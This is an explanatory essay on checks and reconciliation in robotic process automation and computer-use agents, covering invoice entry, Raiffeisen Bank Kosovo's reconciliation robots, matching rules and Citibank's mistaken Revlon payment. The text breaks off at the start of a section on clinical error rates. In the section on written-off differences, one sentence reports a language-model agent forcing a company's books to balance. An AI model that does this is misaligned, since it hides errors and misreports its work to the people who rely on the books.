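# Verification and reconciliation lessons from robotic process automation

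## How office robots worked and what counted as a check

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that does clerical work by operating the screens of other programs. Each robot is a script that logs in with its own user name, opens the forms a clerk would open, copies values from one to another and clicks the same buttons, following fixed rules that a person wrote beforehand. Firms gave robots repetitive, high-volume work. By April 2015 Telefónica O2, a British mobile operator, was using more than 160 robots to process between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015, *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*). Checking every result by hand would use up the labour that the robots save, so a firm has to decide which results to check, how, and when.

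### Why firms drove screens

Most offices run several systems that do not exchange data. Van der Aalst, in *Process Mining and RPA*, describes the workers as the glue between these systems. For example, a clerk reads a customer's address in one system and types it into another. Programmers could join two systems more cleanly by having one call the other through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can use. The workflow management systems of the 1990s did this, but few firms outside banking and insurance adopted them in their pure form, partly because connecting software from different vendors was slow and expensive. Van der Aalst calls RPA the poor man's version of workflow management. It works through the systems' screens and leaves the systems themselves unchanged.

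In 2010, O2 tried both approaches on SIM swaps (giving a customer a new SIM card with the old number). Consultants from Blue Prism, a vendor of RPA software, set up a robot to do the swaps in a two-week pilot. A second team then automated them in three weeks with the process management system that O2 already owned. The deciding difference was cost. O2 projected that robots for ten processes would pay back their cost in 10 months, against up to three years for the other system, because back-office staff could configure the robots while the other system needed software developers. These are O2's own projections, and Blue Prism was the launch sponsor of the research, but they show why robots appealed to O2.

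Working through the screen gave robots less information than an API would have. A program that calls an API normally gets a reply in a fixed format, with an error code if the call failed. A robot gets only what the screen shows. Earlier tools, called "screen scrapers", replayed recorded mouse movements and went wrong when anything on the screen moved. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains that RPA tools instead work with named screen elements. They find a button by a stored description, called a selector, which can itself go out of date. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that eventually built an API for its robot because screen updates kept breaking the robot.

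### Attended and unattended robots

An attended robot starts when a clerk tells it to, usually on the clerk's own computer. An employee might use one to enter the contents of an invoice into the right system. An unattended robot runs on a schedule or a trigger, with nobody watching the screen. It might send out management reports at nine every morning, or archive each invoice once the firm has paid it. Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025), in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, compared the products of 18 vendors and found that all of them offered both kinds.

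An attended robot's work is easier to check because the person who asked for the result is there when it arrives. That person can also feed the robot data and pause or stop it at any time, as *Automated Discovery of Data Transformations for Robotic Process Automation* (2020) points out. Van der Aalst suggests that in some jobs a robot should only fill in the form and leave a person to confirm it. An unattended robot works fast without such a person, so one wrong rule can affect a whole batch of work. *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide for United States agencies by the Federal RPA Community of Practice, warns that a single robot may process batches of tens of thousands of transactions.

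### One invoice, step by step

Suppose an unattended robot has the ordinary task of entering a supplier's invoice in the accounting system. The invoice arrives by email as a scan, with number 40817, a net amount of 1,000.00, tax of 200.00 and a total of 1,200.00.

The robot first passes the scanned document to optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns a picture of text into characters, and gets back the supplier, invoice number, date and amounts. The check at this step is input validation, which means testing the values against rules before using them. For example, the date must be a valid date, and the net amount and tax must add up to the total. If the software misreads an amount of 1,000.00 as 7,000.00, the sum is wrong and the robot stops. A misread invoice number, such as 40877 instead of 40817, passes every rule because nothing else on the page depends on it.

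Next the robot looks up the supplier by typing the name into a search form. The supplier may be listed twice, under an old and a new address, or another firm may have nearly the same name. A well-written script requires exactly one result, then compares a second detail, such as the tax registration number, on the invoice and in the supplier's record. Names on lists are generally weak evidence. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a robot that fetched medical reports from a laboratory's website, and found that the title in the list did not always match the document behind it. They had the robot open each document and search its text before keeping it.

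Then the robot types the values into the fields. The form may still be loading and lose the first characters, or the amount may land in the neighbouring box. To check for this, the robot reads each value back from the screen and compares it with the value the script supplied. This catches entry errors, but it cannot catch the misread invoice number, because the script supplied 40877 and the screen shows 40877.

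After that the robot clicks Save, and the accounting system shows either an error or a confirmation message with a new document number. The script should wait for the message and copy the number. If it doesn't wait, it may carry on past an error box to the next invoice. A confirmation shows only that the system accepted an entry, so an invoice entered under the wrong supplier gets the same message as a correct one.

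Last, the robot records the status, by writing "done" and the document number beside the invoice in its work list. Two things can go wrong here. If the script writes "done" whether or not a confirmation appeared, the result is a silent failure, a run that reports success although its result is wrong. If the robot crashes after Save but before writing the status, the invoice still looks open and the next run enters it a second time. The remedy is to search for the supplier and invoice number before entering anything, or to keep a history of finished items, as Schulz and colleagues did. (A misread number defeats this search too, if the OCR software misreads it differently the second time.)

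When any of these checks fails, the robot should set the invoice aside as an exception and go on to the next one. An exception is a case that the automation cannot finish, or is not allowed to finish, and hands to a person. Handling exceptions is a large part of the work in practice, but only one of the RPA definitions compared in the literature review *Robotic Process Automation* (2020) mentions that people have to do it.

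The remaining check comes days or weeks later, when an accountant or another robot compares the entries in the accounting system with a record that somebody else kept, such as the supplier's statement of what the firm owes. This is called reconciliation, and it means comparing two separate records of the same events item by item, under rules for what counts as a match, and explaining every difference. It reveals the misread number, which every earlier check had compared only with a copy of itself. The supplier's statement lists an invoice 40817 that the accounting system lacks, and the accounting system has an invoice 40877 that the supplier never sent.

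### Preventive and detective controls

Auditors call a check made before an action takes effect a preventive control, and one made afterwards, to find errors that got through, a detective control. In the invoice example, the action takes effect with the click on Save. Input validation, the comparison of tax numbers, the search for duplicates and the reading back of typed values all happen before the click, so they are preventive as long as the script stops when one of them fails. The confirmation message and reconciliation come after it, so they are detective.

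Whether a check is preventive or detective depends on the action in question. If a firm reconciles its accounts on Thursdays and pays its invoices on Fridays, the reconciliation is a detective check on the entries and a preventive check on the payments. Payments are harder to undo than entries, so the timing of a check can matter as much as its quality.

People can act as either sort of control. Robots may handle transactions worth millions of dollars. For these, the Community of Practice recommends building human approvals into the robot's sequence, so that an analyst has to approve certain categories of transaction before the next major step, though it accepts that this slows the process. Banks have long had a similar rule for their own staff, called maker-checker, under which one person enters a transaction and another approves it before it takes effect. The 2025 edition of the GAO's *Standards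 for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, which United States agencies follow, also gives priority to preventive controls.

The Community of Practice uses the terms more loosely. It lists monitoring and error logs among its "preventative measures", although a log records an error that has already happened. It also points out that a robot can itself be a detective control. An employee may have time to audit only a tenth of the transactions, while a robot might check all of them and send those that break a rule to a person. Detective controls also pick up things they weren't designed to find. During O2's pilot, the robot made so many transactions in so short a time that the fraud and security team went looking for an intruder. The team had noticed the unusual volume of work, but its alarm could not show whether the entries were correct.

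Testing is a preventive control on the script rather than on individual invoices. RPA tools are easy enough to use that one person could write, test and run a robot within days, so the Community of Practice wants a different party to do each step. It also wants the process owner, who did the task before the robot, to confirm the results in a test environment before the robot touches real records. These controls depend on the fact that a robot can only do what its script contains. According to the guide, this makes robots less risky than human users on a strict view of compliance.

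The amount of checking a robot needs depends on what an error costs. Wornow and colleagues interviewed the head of revenue operations at a large company that had automated a single invoice process. The robot was right only 60% of the time at first and reached 95% after six months of improvement. A wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the company kept two full-time employees on the robot to fix problems, add new invoice formats and inspect its output. An outside firm also reviewed batches by hand. Even so, five people with the robot did work that had taken 20.

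O2, by contrast, removed checks. Its order process was 99.99% accurate, so it stopped having people verify that orders had gone out. The manager in charge said that checkers went through hundreds of thousands of orders to potentially find one failure. At 99.99% accuracy, 100,000 orders would contain about ten failures, though finding them may still not be worth the wages. O2 also stopped verifying that a block on the customer's account had come off after a SIM swap, because this task was now automatic. This reason seems weaker to me. A robot doesn't make typing slips from tiredness, but a mistake in its rules repeats in every case they cover, and verification is one of the places where that mistake would show. O2 could still learn of failures from customers, who call when something has not happened. Those calls fell by more than 80% a year, which is some evidence that the robots were not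 failing on a large scale.

### The computer-use agent

A computer-use agent works on the same screens as an office robot, and to an observer the two look much the same as they fill in forms and click buttons. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. The agent receives a goal in words ("enter this invoice and save it"), takes in the current screen, and decides its own clicks and keystrokes.

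*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines such agents by a loop, in which the system takes a step, observes the outcome and adapts its strategy. According to the same paper, rule-based automation also has a loop, so the loop alone does not separate an agent from a robot. They differ in where the steps come from. Schulz and colleagues built one of each for the same task. They programmed the robot's every interaction with the page. They gave the agent a description of the task in ordinary language, and it chose each action as it went, based on its interpretation of the page. Some systems mix the two approaches. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) describes workflows in which people fix the sequence in advance and a language model does some of the steps.

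When a supplier is in the system twice, a robot does whatever its script has for that case, such as stopping or opening the first result. It does the same for every such invoice until somebody edits the script. An agent might open both records, compare the addresses and pick the right one, which is why a firm would want an agent. On the next run it might take the first result without comparing them, or create a third record because the name on the invoice is spelled slightly differently. Nobody could have reviewed the agent's actions beforehand because they weren't written down.

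A test of a robot covers the steps it will take tomorrow, provided that the screens and documents stay the same, but an agent may take different steps on each run, so a test covers only the steps it took that time. The same difference affects checks during a run. If a robot's script includes reading back a value, the robot does it every time. An agent instructed to read back each value may do so on one run and skip it on another, so the check is only certain to happen if ordinary software around the agent does the comparison.

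A robot writes "done" when a condition set by a person is met, such as the appearance of a document number. In the most autonomous designs that Weber describes, a model reasons, acts, looks at the result and repeats until it judges the task complete. Unless something outside the model tests the result, "done" is then the model's assessment of its own work.

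## A Kosovo bank's reconciliation robots

When a robot or agent marks a task "done", that status needs to be checked against a record that the robot or agent did not write. Banks do this daily through reconciliation. *Automating Financial Reconciliation*, which Azemi and Bala wrote for a 2025 conference on business process management, describes how Raiffeisen Bank Kosovo, where Azemi works, gave part of this work to three robots. Because the robots do the checking here, the bank has to know what their comparisons can and cannot find.

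### Ten steps and three robots

The bank's reconciliation process has ten steps. Staff choose the accounts and period to reconcile, collect the records, convert them to a common format and match the transactions. They investigate mismatches, post corrections to the accounts and send the result to a supervisor for approval. Then they archive the files, report to managers and auditors, and look for ways to prevent the same mismatches. Most of the manual work lay between matching and archiving, and the bank picked three especially slow tasks to automate with Blue Prism, the software that O2 had used.

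One task was the daily reconciliation of card transactions. A clerk used to take a card number from a shared Excel sheet and look up its account in T24, the bank's main accounting system. The clerk generated a statement for that account and picked out the payments by their codes. The robot now does this every day for the previous day's file and saves the results in the same sheet. It cannot reliably identify payments with comments such as "Reversed", "Closed" or "DC", so staff still handle these, along with any transaction that is missing or does not match.

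The Mastercard task was mostly copying. Every day staff transferred figures from a PDF and six other files into a main Excel sheet. On Mondays, when they had the weekend's transactions to get through, this could take three hours, and if they found a discrepancy they had to start again. The robot does the copying and leaves only the anomalies to staff.

Employees used to read more than 160 cash machine journal files, the logs in which each machine records its transactions. They extracted the remaining balances and recent deposits for a report that the front office uses to plan refills, and they matched the fee for each transaction. The robot now extracts the figures and emails the report. A statistical model also predicts which machines will soon need cash.

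The robots' reports highlight matched, unmatched and suspicious entries. The operations team still has to find out why an entry did not match, and Azemi and Bala call exception handling a remaining bottleneck.

### Time saved, and errors

| Task | Staff time per day before (minutes) | Robot running time per day (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily card transactions | 298.95 | 60 |
| Mastercard | 60 | 2 |
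| Cash machines | 67.5 | 8 |
| Total | 426.45 | 70 |

Azemi and Bala subtract the robots' running time from the staff time and arrive at a saving of about 2,100 hours a year, or 1.47 full-time posts. Nobody has to sit beside a robot while it runs, so the bank may have saved more than the 356 minutes a day that the table implies. But the paper does not report the time staff still spend on exceptions, so the bank may have saved less. The yearly figure also assumes 365 days, which is fair if the weekend's transactions take as long on Monday as they would have taken on the day. With 250 days, the saving would be about one post.

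The paper measures time but not errors. It claims "near-zero error rates" on standard inputs but gives no error counts from before or after the change, and no method for counting errors. It also reports a 100% success rate on routine business days, which seems to mean that the runs finished, but a run can finish and still fail silently. Some gain in accuracy is plausible, because the paper describes frequent but minor errors in the old manual work. To measure the gain, the bank could have had a clerk redo a sample of days by hand and counted how often the robot missed a match or made a wrong one. Wrong matches matter more, because staff investigate unmatched items but have little reason to recheck matched ones.

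### How matching works

Azemi and Bala do not print the robots' matching rules, but accounting software matches records in much the same way everywhere. Before comparing two records, it normalises them, or converts them to one format. Qiu (2026), in *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises*, a practitioner's guide without measurements, lists the typical obstacles as inconsistent date formats, leading zeros in account codes and variant spellings of names. A computer treats "00417" and "417" as different account codes until a rule removes the zeros. Qiu also loads the original records into storage that nobody can alter, so that anyone can repeat the comparison later.

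The next choice is the key, the field or set of fields that identifies the same event in both records. A payment reference is a good key because it should occur only once. Qiu recommends exact keys over similarity scores because an auditor can then see why each pair matched. But the two systems may not share a key. In Qiu's illustrative case, a broadband company's activation system identifies a customer's line by a ten-digit circuit number, while its billing system uses a twelve-digit account number. A software update breaks the translation between the two without producing an error message, and some customers get internet service but no bills. Neither system checks the other, so only a comparison of activations with bills reveals the missing bills.

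Even genuine pairs can differ a little, which is why matching rules include tolerances. Oracle's *Overview of Tolerance Rules* gives the usual reasons: a cheque may clear weeks after the firm issues it, a bank may take a fee out of the amount, and currency conversion produces rounding differences. A firm might allow a difference of 5 dollars or 1%, whichever is smaller. A bank line of 100 dollars can then match a transaction of between 99 and 101 dollars. *A Predicate-Based Model for Computation over State Spaces* (2026) puts the whole rule on one line, for a bank transaction $a$ and an accounting record $b$:

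$$C(a,b) = (|\text{amount}(a) - \text{amount}(b)| \le \tau) \wedge (|\text{date}(a) - \text{date}(b)| \le \delta) \wedge (\text{reference}(a) = \text{reference}(b))$$

Here $\tau$ is the tolerance for the amount, $\delta$ is the tolerance for the date in days, and $\wedge$ means "and". The pair matches only if all three conditions hold.

When several records satisfy the rule, the engine described in Oracle's *Understanding the Transaction Matching Engine* takes the one that the firm loaded first, unless the user has set it to leave ambiguous cases unmatched. This is convenient, but two payments of the same amount on the same day can end up with each other's matching records. Workday's *Create Matching Rule Sets for Bank Reconciliation* describes reducing this risk by running the strictest rule first and applying looser rules only to what is left. A firm can also have a loose rule suggest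 a match for a person to accept or reject.

The software matches entries one to one before it matches them in groups. Groups are necessary because a bank may spread one electronic payment over two days' statements, or show a card payment and its fee as separate lines. The software adds up the lines that share an attribute, such as a reference, and compares the sums. Without a shared attribute, it can use only the amounts, which makes the problem much harder. *The Subset Sum Matching Problem* (Wu, Torres and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan, shows that deciding whether any group on one side has the same total as a group on the other is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Just 20 open entries can form more than a million groups, and one of these may add up to the right amount by accident. Removing the certain one-to-one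 pairs first leaves fewer entries to combine and so fewer accidental matches.

The remaining records form a list of unmatched items, which have no agreeing record on the other side. The software can attach a reason to each item. Oracle's *Processing Reconciliation Errors and Exceptions* lists reasons such as "Not Found In System", "Amounts Not Equal", "Duplicate Transaction" and "Ambiguous Match". These describe the result of the comparison, and a person still has to find the cause. Qiu dates each item when it enters the list and escalates it if it is still open after a set period, such as 14 days.

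### A month-end example

Suppose a small firm compares its cash book, where it records its own payments, with its bank statement for June. Amounts must match exactly, but dates may differ by up to three days. The bank writes references in the form "P-0201", so the software first converts them to the firm's format.

| Reference | Cash book | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| P201 | 24 June, 1,000.00 | 24 June, 1,000.00 |
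| P202 | 25 June, 540.00 | 26 June, 450.00 |
| P203 | 26 June, 1,200.00 | 26 June, 700.00 and 27 June, 500.00 |
| P204 | 30 June, 300.00 | no entry |
| D77 | no entry | 27 June, 90.00 |
| Total | 3,040.00 | 2,740.00 |

P201 matches immediately. P203 fails the one-to-one rule, but the two bank lines share its reference and add up to 1,200.00, so it matches as a group.

P202 has the right reference and a date within tolerance, but the amounts differ by 90.00 because somebody entered 540 instead of 450. Swapping two neighbouring digits $a$ and $b$ changes a number by a multiple of nine, since $(10a + b) - (10b + a) = 9(a - b)$. Bookkeepers therefore suspect transposed digits when a difference is divisible by nine, although other mistakes can also produce such a difference.

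P204 is probably a timing difference. The firm recorded the payment on 30 June and the bank will process it on 2 July, so it belongs on the next statement. On 30 June, however, it looks the same as a payment that never left the firm, so the item has to stay open until the July statement arrives. D77 is an insurance premium that the bank collected by direct debit but nobody entered in the cash book.

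Now suppose that the firm had compared only control totals, which are the sums of each set of records. The cash book total is 300.00 higher than the bank statement total. The clerk subtracts the 300.00 for P204, which has not cleared, and the totals agree. The wrong amount in P202 makes the cash book 90.00 too high and the missing premium makes it 90.00 too low, so the errors cancel. The clerk sees no difference to explain, although the supplier's account and the insurance costs are both wrong.

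Counting the items as well as adding them up would have helped here. Once the clerk allows for P204 and the split payment, the cash book accounts for four of the five bank lines. But neither check would have caught a swap between the amounts of two payments.

The same thing can happen inside a matching rule. Oracle's engine can match many records to many others. In one of its worked examples, a store has four transactions in one system (715, 595, 960 and −138 dollars) and six in the other (387, 211, 378, 342, 714 and 100). The engine accepts the match because both groups add up to 2,132 dollars, although no line on one side equals a line on the other. This is reasonable when a store groups its takings differently for banking than for its records. The firm can tell from the match that the totals agree, but not whether any one of the ten lines is right.

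Control totals are easy to compute and good for detecting incomplete files. Regulators also accept comparisons of balances. Under the client money rules in *CASS 7.15 Records, accounts and reconciliations*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm that holds money for clients must compare the balance of each client bank account, currency by currency, with the bank's statement. The firm's duty to investigate a discrepancy starts only when the balances differ.

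### Differences that the software writes off

Tolerances hide some errors by design. When a difference falls within the tolerance, Oracle's cash management software matches the pair and automatically creates an entry for the difference. If a bank wrongly charges 0.90 on each of 10,000 payments a month and the tolerance is 1.00, every payment matches, no exception appears, and the firm writes off 9,000.00 a month. A firm can catch this by adding up the automatic entries and investigating why they are growing.

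A user of Oracle's PeopleSoft software can also force two unequal amounts to reconcile, and the software then generates a balancing transaction. This is sensible for a one-cent difference, but for a large one it removes the evidence of an error without correcting it. A language-model agent that kept a company's books has also forced them to balance. The guidance on custody (the safekeeping of clients' investments) in the FCA's *CASS 6.6 Records, accounts and reconciliations* lists "balancing" entries among the items that might make a firm overstate or understate what it holds.

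### What reconciliation cannot see

Reconciliation finds disagreements between two records, so it misses any error that both contain. Suppose a clerk types 7,000.00 for an invoice of 1,000.00, and the firm pays it. The cash book and the bank statement both show 7,000.00, because the bank carried out the firm's own instruction. The bank statement is good evidence that the payment happened but weak evidence that the firm owed the money. The supplier's statement would reveal the error because it would show a charge of 1,000.00. The choice of the second record therefore matters as much as the matching rules.

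Reconciliation also can't detect an event that is missing from both records. If a shop assistant pockets the cash from a sale without ringing it up, the till and bank records still agree because neither includes the sale. To find such losses, a firm needs evidence from outside both records, such as a stock count. The FCA requires firms that hold physical assets for clients, such as paper share certificates, to count them at least every six months and compare the count with their records. If a firm counts in stages, somebody can hide a shortage in one group of assets with items borrowed from another. Auditors call this "teeming and lading", and the FCA expects firms that count in stages to document their safeguards against it.

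The cash-machine robot at Raiffeisen produces a report that can be mistaken for a reconciliation. The robot matches fees to transactions, but it takes the balances it sends to the front office from the machines' own journals, and Azemi and Bala describe no second record that it checks them against. If a journal has the wrong balance, the report will too. Staff could find the error by counting the cash when they refill the machine.

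A third gap is the fields that nobody compares. The standard criteria in Oracle's *Reconciliation Matching Rules* are amount, date, reference and transaction type. Unless a firm adds a condition on the other party's name or bank account, a payment can go to the wrong account and still match. Language models that do bookkeeping also make errors in such fields. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of one model's entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong supporting documents, which no total would reveal.

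Reconciliation also happens after the transaction. Citibank discovered its mistaken payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon during reconciliation the next day, after the money had gone out.

### Why the two records must be independent

Comparing two records is useful only to the extent that they are kept separately. Under the custody rules in the FCA's *Records, accounts and reconciliations* (2023), a firm may check its total holdings against its client-by-client records only if it maintains the two separately and can compare them. If it produced the total by adding up the client records, the two would always agree, even when a client's record was wrong.

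The client money rules apply the same idea to outside records. Every business day, a firm must compare the amount its ledgers show it owes clients with the balance its own cash book shows in the client accounts. It may not use figures from the bank's statements for this comparison. It must also compare its own records with the bank's, at least once a month and in most cases daily. If the firm copied the bank's figures into its cash book, this second check would only compare the bank's figures with themselves.

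The rules also cover the period before anyone knows which record is right. If one record indicates that the firm should be holding more client money, the firm must assume that record is accurate and pay in its own money until it resolves the discrepancy. This gives the firm a reason to investigate quickly.

Using one robot both to write a record and to compare it weakens this separation. In the earlier example, the robot entered invoice 40817 as 40877. If the supplier's statement is also a scan, and the same robot reads it with the same software, it may misread the number the same way and find a match. A shared lookup table can cause a similar problem. If the table gives the wrong account for a card, the robot posts the payment to that account and later finds it there. Even when two organisations wrote the records, the robot compares its own readings of them, and those readings can share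 an error.

A robot that can edit a record it checks can erase a discrepancy by changing the record, for instance if somebody gave it a rule for clearing old exceptions. Having a separate robot do the comparison, with its own login and read-only access to both records, prevents this. It also helps if a different person writes the second robot's script and the script takes its data directly from the two sources. If both robots use the same OCR software, they can still make the same misreading, and the comparison can miss it.

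Raiffeisen's robots are in a better position than the invoice robot because the accounts in T24 and the files on the shared drive appear to be separate records, which the robots mainly read. But the daily robot saves its results in the same Excel sheet from which it takes the card numbers. That sheet shows the robot's reading of the evidence, so a supervisor has to open T24 and the original files to check it. Azemi and Bala do not say whether anyone does this for a sample of the matched payments.

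If a robot that both enters and compares items does not run, neither job gets done, and the empty list of unmatched items can look like a day without problems. A separate check that the comparison ran, and on how many items, would distinguish a failed run from a day without problems.

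## Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment

Raiffeisen's robots check transactions after they happen, while banks use the maker-checker rule to stop a wrong payment before it leaves. On 11 August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment to Revlon's lenders, and the bank sent out $894 million that it had meant to keep. Staff filled in the form by hand and other staff checked it, with no robot involved. The way these approvals failed is still relevant to automation, because the Federal RPA Community of Practice recommends the same kind of human approval for robots that handle large sums.

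The lawsuit that followed left an unusually detailed record. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York established the facts in 2021, and the Second Circuit appeals court repeated them almost word for word in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

### The loan and the payment screen

In 2016 Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a large group of lenders. Citibank, as administrative agent, collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. The principal was not due until September 2023. By August 2020 Revlon was in such trouble that investors were trading the debt at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

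Five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of this loan for shares of a newer one. In such an exchange, the borrower pays the interest that has built up so far but does not repay the principal. For administrative convenience, Revlon decided to pay the interest to all the lenders that day, not just those five. Citibank should therefore have sent out $7.8 million of interest and no principal.

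Citibank processed loans and sent wire transfers with a program called Flexcube. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to record the exchange in Flexcube was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, which made the program pay interest to every lender. Staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account for entries that move no money out of the bank, so they could set the loan up again with the remaining lenders.

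Most payments in Flexcube went to outside parties, so the program sent every payment out by wire by default. To override this, the user ticked boxes on a menu and typed an account number beside each. Citibank's manual required the wash account in three fields, but the team believed one was enough.

| Field | Required by the manual | Entered on 11 August |
|---|---|---|
| FRONT | Wash account | Not set |
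| FUND | Wash account | Not set |
| PRINCIPAL | Wash account | Wash account |

The mistake is easy to understand because the team wanted to hold back the principal and one field was called PRINCIPAL. It was expensive because Flexcube sent the money out by default when the override was incomplete. If Flexcube had held every payment until the user named an outside account, the same misunderstanding would probably have left the money inside the bank.

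### Three approvals

Citibank added a third person to maker-checker and called the process "six-eye" approval. A maker entered the payment, a checker verified it, and an approver gave final consent. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian company, in a group that handled only Citibank's business. The approver was a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware.

At about 4:00 p.m. the team received instructions to pay the interest and send the principal to the wash account. Revlon's money for the interest arrived at 4:54 p.m. Between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. the maker entered the transaction and set only the PRINCIPAL field. He then emailed the checker for approval, writing that the principal was going to the wash account.

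The checker reviewed the entry, came to the same conclusion, and emailed the approver that the principal was "set to Wash". The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that staff called the stop sign: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." The warning didn't give an amount or distinguish interest from principal. The checker meant to send the interest out of the bank, so the warning matched what he expected, and he clicked "YES" to continue. He would presumably have seen the same warning if all three fields had been right, so it gave him no reason to stop.

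Shortly after 6:00 p.m. the checker told the team the payment was complete. At 6:53 p.m. the maker sent him the supporting documents, including screenshots taken after the payment. The screenshots showed $7.8 million of interest and $894 million of principal under the heading "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing wrong because he assumed the $894 million was the transfer to the wash account.

### Discovery the next morning

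At about 9:00 a.m. on 12 August, the checker began a routine reconciliation. He opened a program that listed "cash breaks", or differences between the payments the bank had expected to make and receive the day before and the money that actually moved. He quickly found very large differences, and at 9:37 a.m. he emailed the approver to say that the principal seemed to have gone out.

The person who had verified the entry and clicked past the warning found the error on the second day because he now had a record of money leaving the bank, which did not depend on how anyone understood the Flexcube fields. Three people had looked at the screen on the first day, but they all misread it in the same way, so a separate record was more useful for catching this error than a separate reviewer.

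The team first blamed a software fault. The approver told the technical support group that his staff had ticked the right boxes, and attached screenshots as proof. He also warned his own team that the wash account selection in Flexcube was not working. All three still believed that one field was enough, so they thought the program must have caused the wrong result. During the day, the approver learned that the program had worked as designed.

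At 1:53 p.m. he told colleagues that 315 lenders had each received a share of $893,944,008.52. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., almost five hours after the checker's email. The principal had come from Citibank's own funds, because Revlon had not intended to make that payment.

Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million, but ten managers acting for 126 other lenders refused to return about $500 million. In 2021 Judge Furman ruled that they could keep the money, because Revlon owed it to their clients and they had no notice of the mistake. In September 2022 the Second Circuit vacated this judgment and sent the case back. It found that the managers had notice and that the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment.

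### Why the approvals failed together

Maker-checker works well against slips. If the maker had typed the wrong account number or forgotten the PRINCIPAL field, the checker would have had a good chance of noticing, because he knew what the entry should look like. But the maker filled in the form as he intended, and the two people who reviewed it shared his mistaken belief about how to fill it in, so they approved it.

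A shared belief can make reviewers much less effective at catching errors together. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, cite studies from other fields in which human inspectors had error rates between 16.4% and 30.0%. If each of three reviewers misses 20% of bad payments, and their misses are independent, all three miss $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of them.

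Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a belief that all the reviewers share. For a share $c$ of bad payments, everyone is wrong together. For the rest, each reviewer misses the error separately with probability $q$. The chance that all $n$ reviewers miss it is

$$P_n = c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $q = 1/9$, a single reviewer still misses 20%. Two reviewers together miss 11.1%, three miss 10.1%, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 10%. The assumption that half the misses are shared is only for illustration, and the true share will vary with the form and the staff. It is probably highest for unusual transactions that go through a workaround, because staff learn the workaround from one another.

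The way approval was requested made the error harder to catch, because both reviewers knew what they were supposed to find before they looked. The maker emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account and asked him to check it. The checker repeated this to the approver, who repeated it back. The approver might have found the error if he had first had to write down, from the manual, which fields needed the wash account.

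The other way to find the error was to compare the payment with a record of what should leave the bank. Two such records existed that day. The first showed the money received from Revlon, which covered only the interest. The maker put this record in the same package as the screenshots showing $894 million. The second was the set of notices the team had sent to the lenders at about 5:30 p.m., which stated the interest each lender would receive and did not mention principal.

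The courts' account does not describe anyone at Citibank comparing either of these with the outgoing wires before release. Early on 12 August, a fund administrator outside the bank emailed HPS, one of the managers that later refused to return the money, to say that a full repayment had arrived although Citibank's notice did not indicate one.

Comparing the outgoing total with the money received for the payment would have caught the error. Citibank's program was about to send $901.8 million against roughly $7.8 million received, and no tolerance rule would allow a difference that large. Showing the outgoing total in the stop-sign warning would also have given the checker a figure to question.

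Automation alone would not have prevented the mistaken payment. According to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*, Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that needed automating. But someone who shared the team's belief that setting one field was enough would have written that into the script, and the robot would have repeated the mistake in every such exchange. Building the robot might still have helped indirectly, because a trial run in a test environment would have shown the principal among the outgoing wires before any real money was at stake.

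### Experiments on checking data entry

One case cannot show how often human checks fail, but psychologists have measured this for a simpler task, copying data from paper sheets into a computer. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, trained 195 undergraduates and assigned them at random to one of three methods. One group entered the data once, another entered it and then checked it by eye (visual checking), and the third entered it twice and corrected any mismatches between the two versions (double entry). Each participant entered 30 sheets containing six types of data.

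The visual checkers had 2,958% more errors than the double-entry group, or about 30 times as many, and were not significantly more accurate than the people who never checked. Because of these errors, two thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how well the items on a questionnaire agree with one another. Some values were wrong by more than 0.40. The participants were students working on unfamiliar sheets, so the gap may be a different size for experienced clerks.

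Other experiments had similar results. In the conference poster *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (Hensley, Grob and Barchard, 2011), participants were again randomly assigned to one of three checking methods. Visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data. Double entry and reading the data aloud both did significantly better than visual checking.

*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) came closer to an approver's situation, because its participants checked other people's entries. The researchers put deliberate errors into 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than the other methods, although it was slower than reading aloud alone. For one type of data, reading aloud alone also beat visual checking.

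The likely reason is that people checking by eye can see what they expect to see. The entry looks like the original, nearly all entries are right, and nothing forces them to read every digit. In double entry, they have to enter the value again from the sheet, and the computer can compare the two entries.

The 2019 study showed that double entry has its own weakness. When the two versions disagree, people may focus on making them match and pay too little attention to the original. Barchard and colleagues suggest directing attention back to the original sheets, perhaps by having a new person resolve the mismatches. Approvals have the same weakness, since three people can agree with one another without any of them checking the original instructions.

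### Error rates in clinical research

Garza and colleagues looked at data from working research projects instead of experiments. They collected 93 papers, published between 1978 and 2008, that reported error rates in clinical databases. After removing outliers, they pooled the rates for four ways of getting data into the database.

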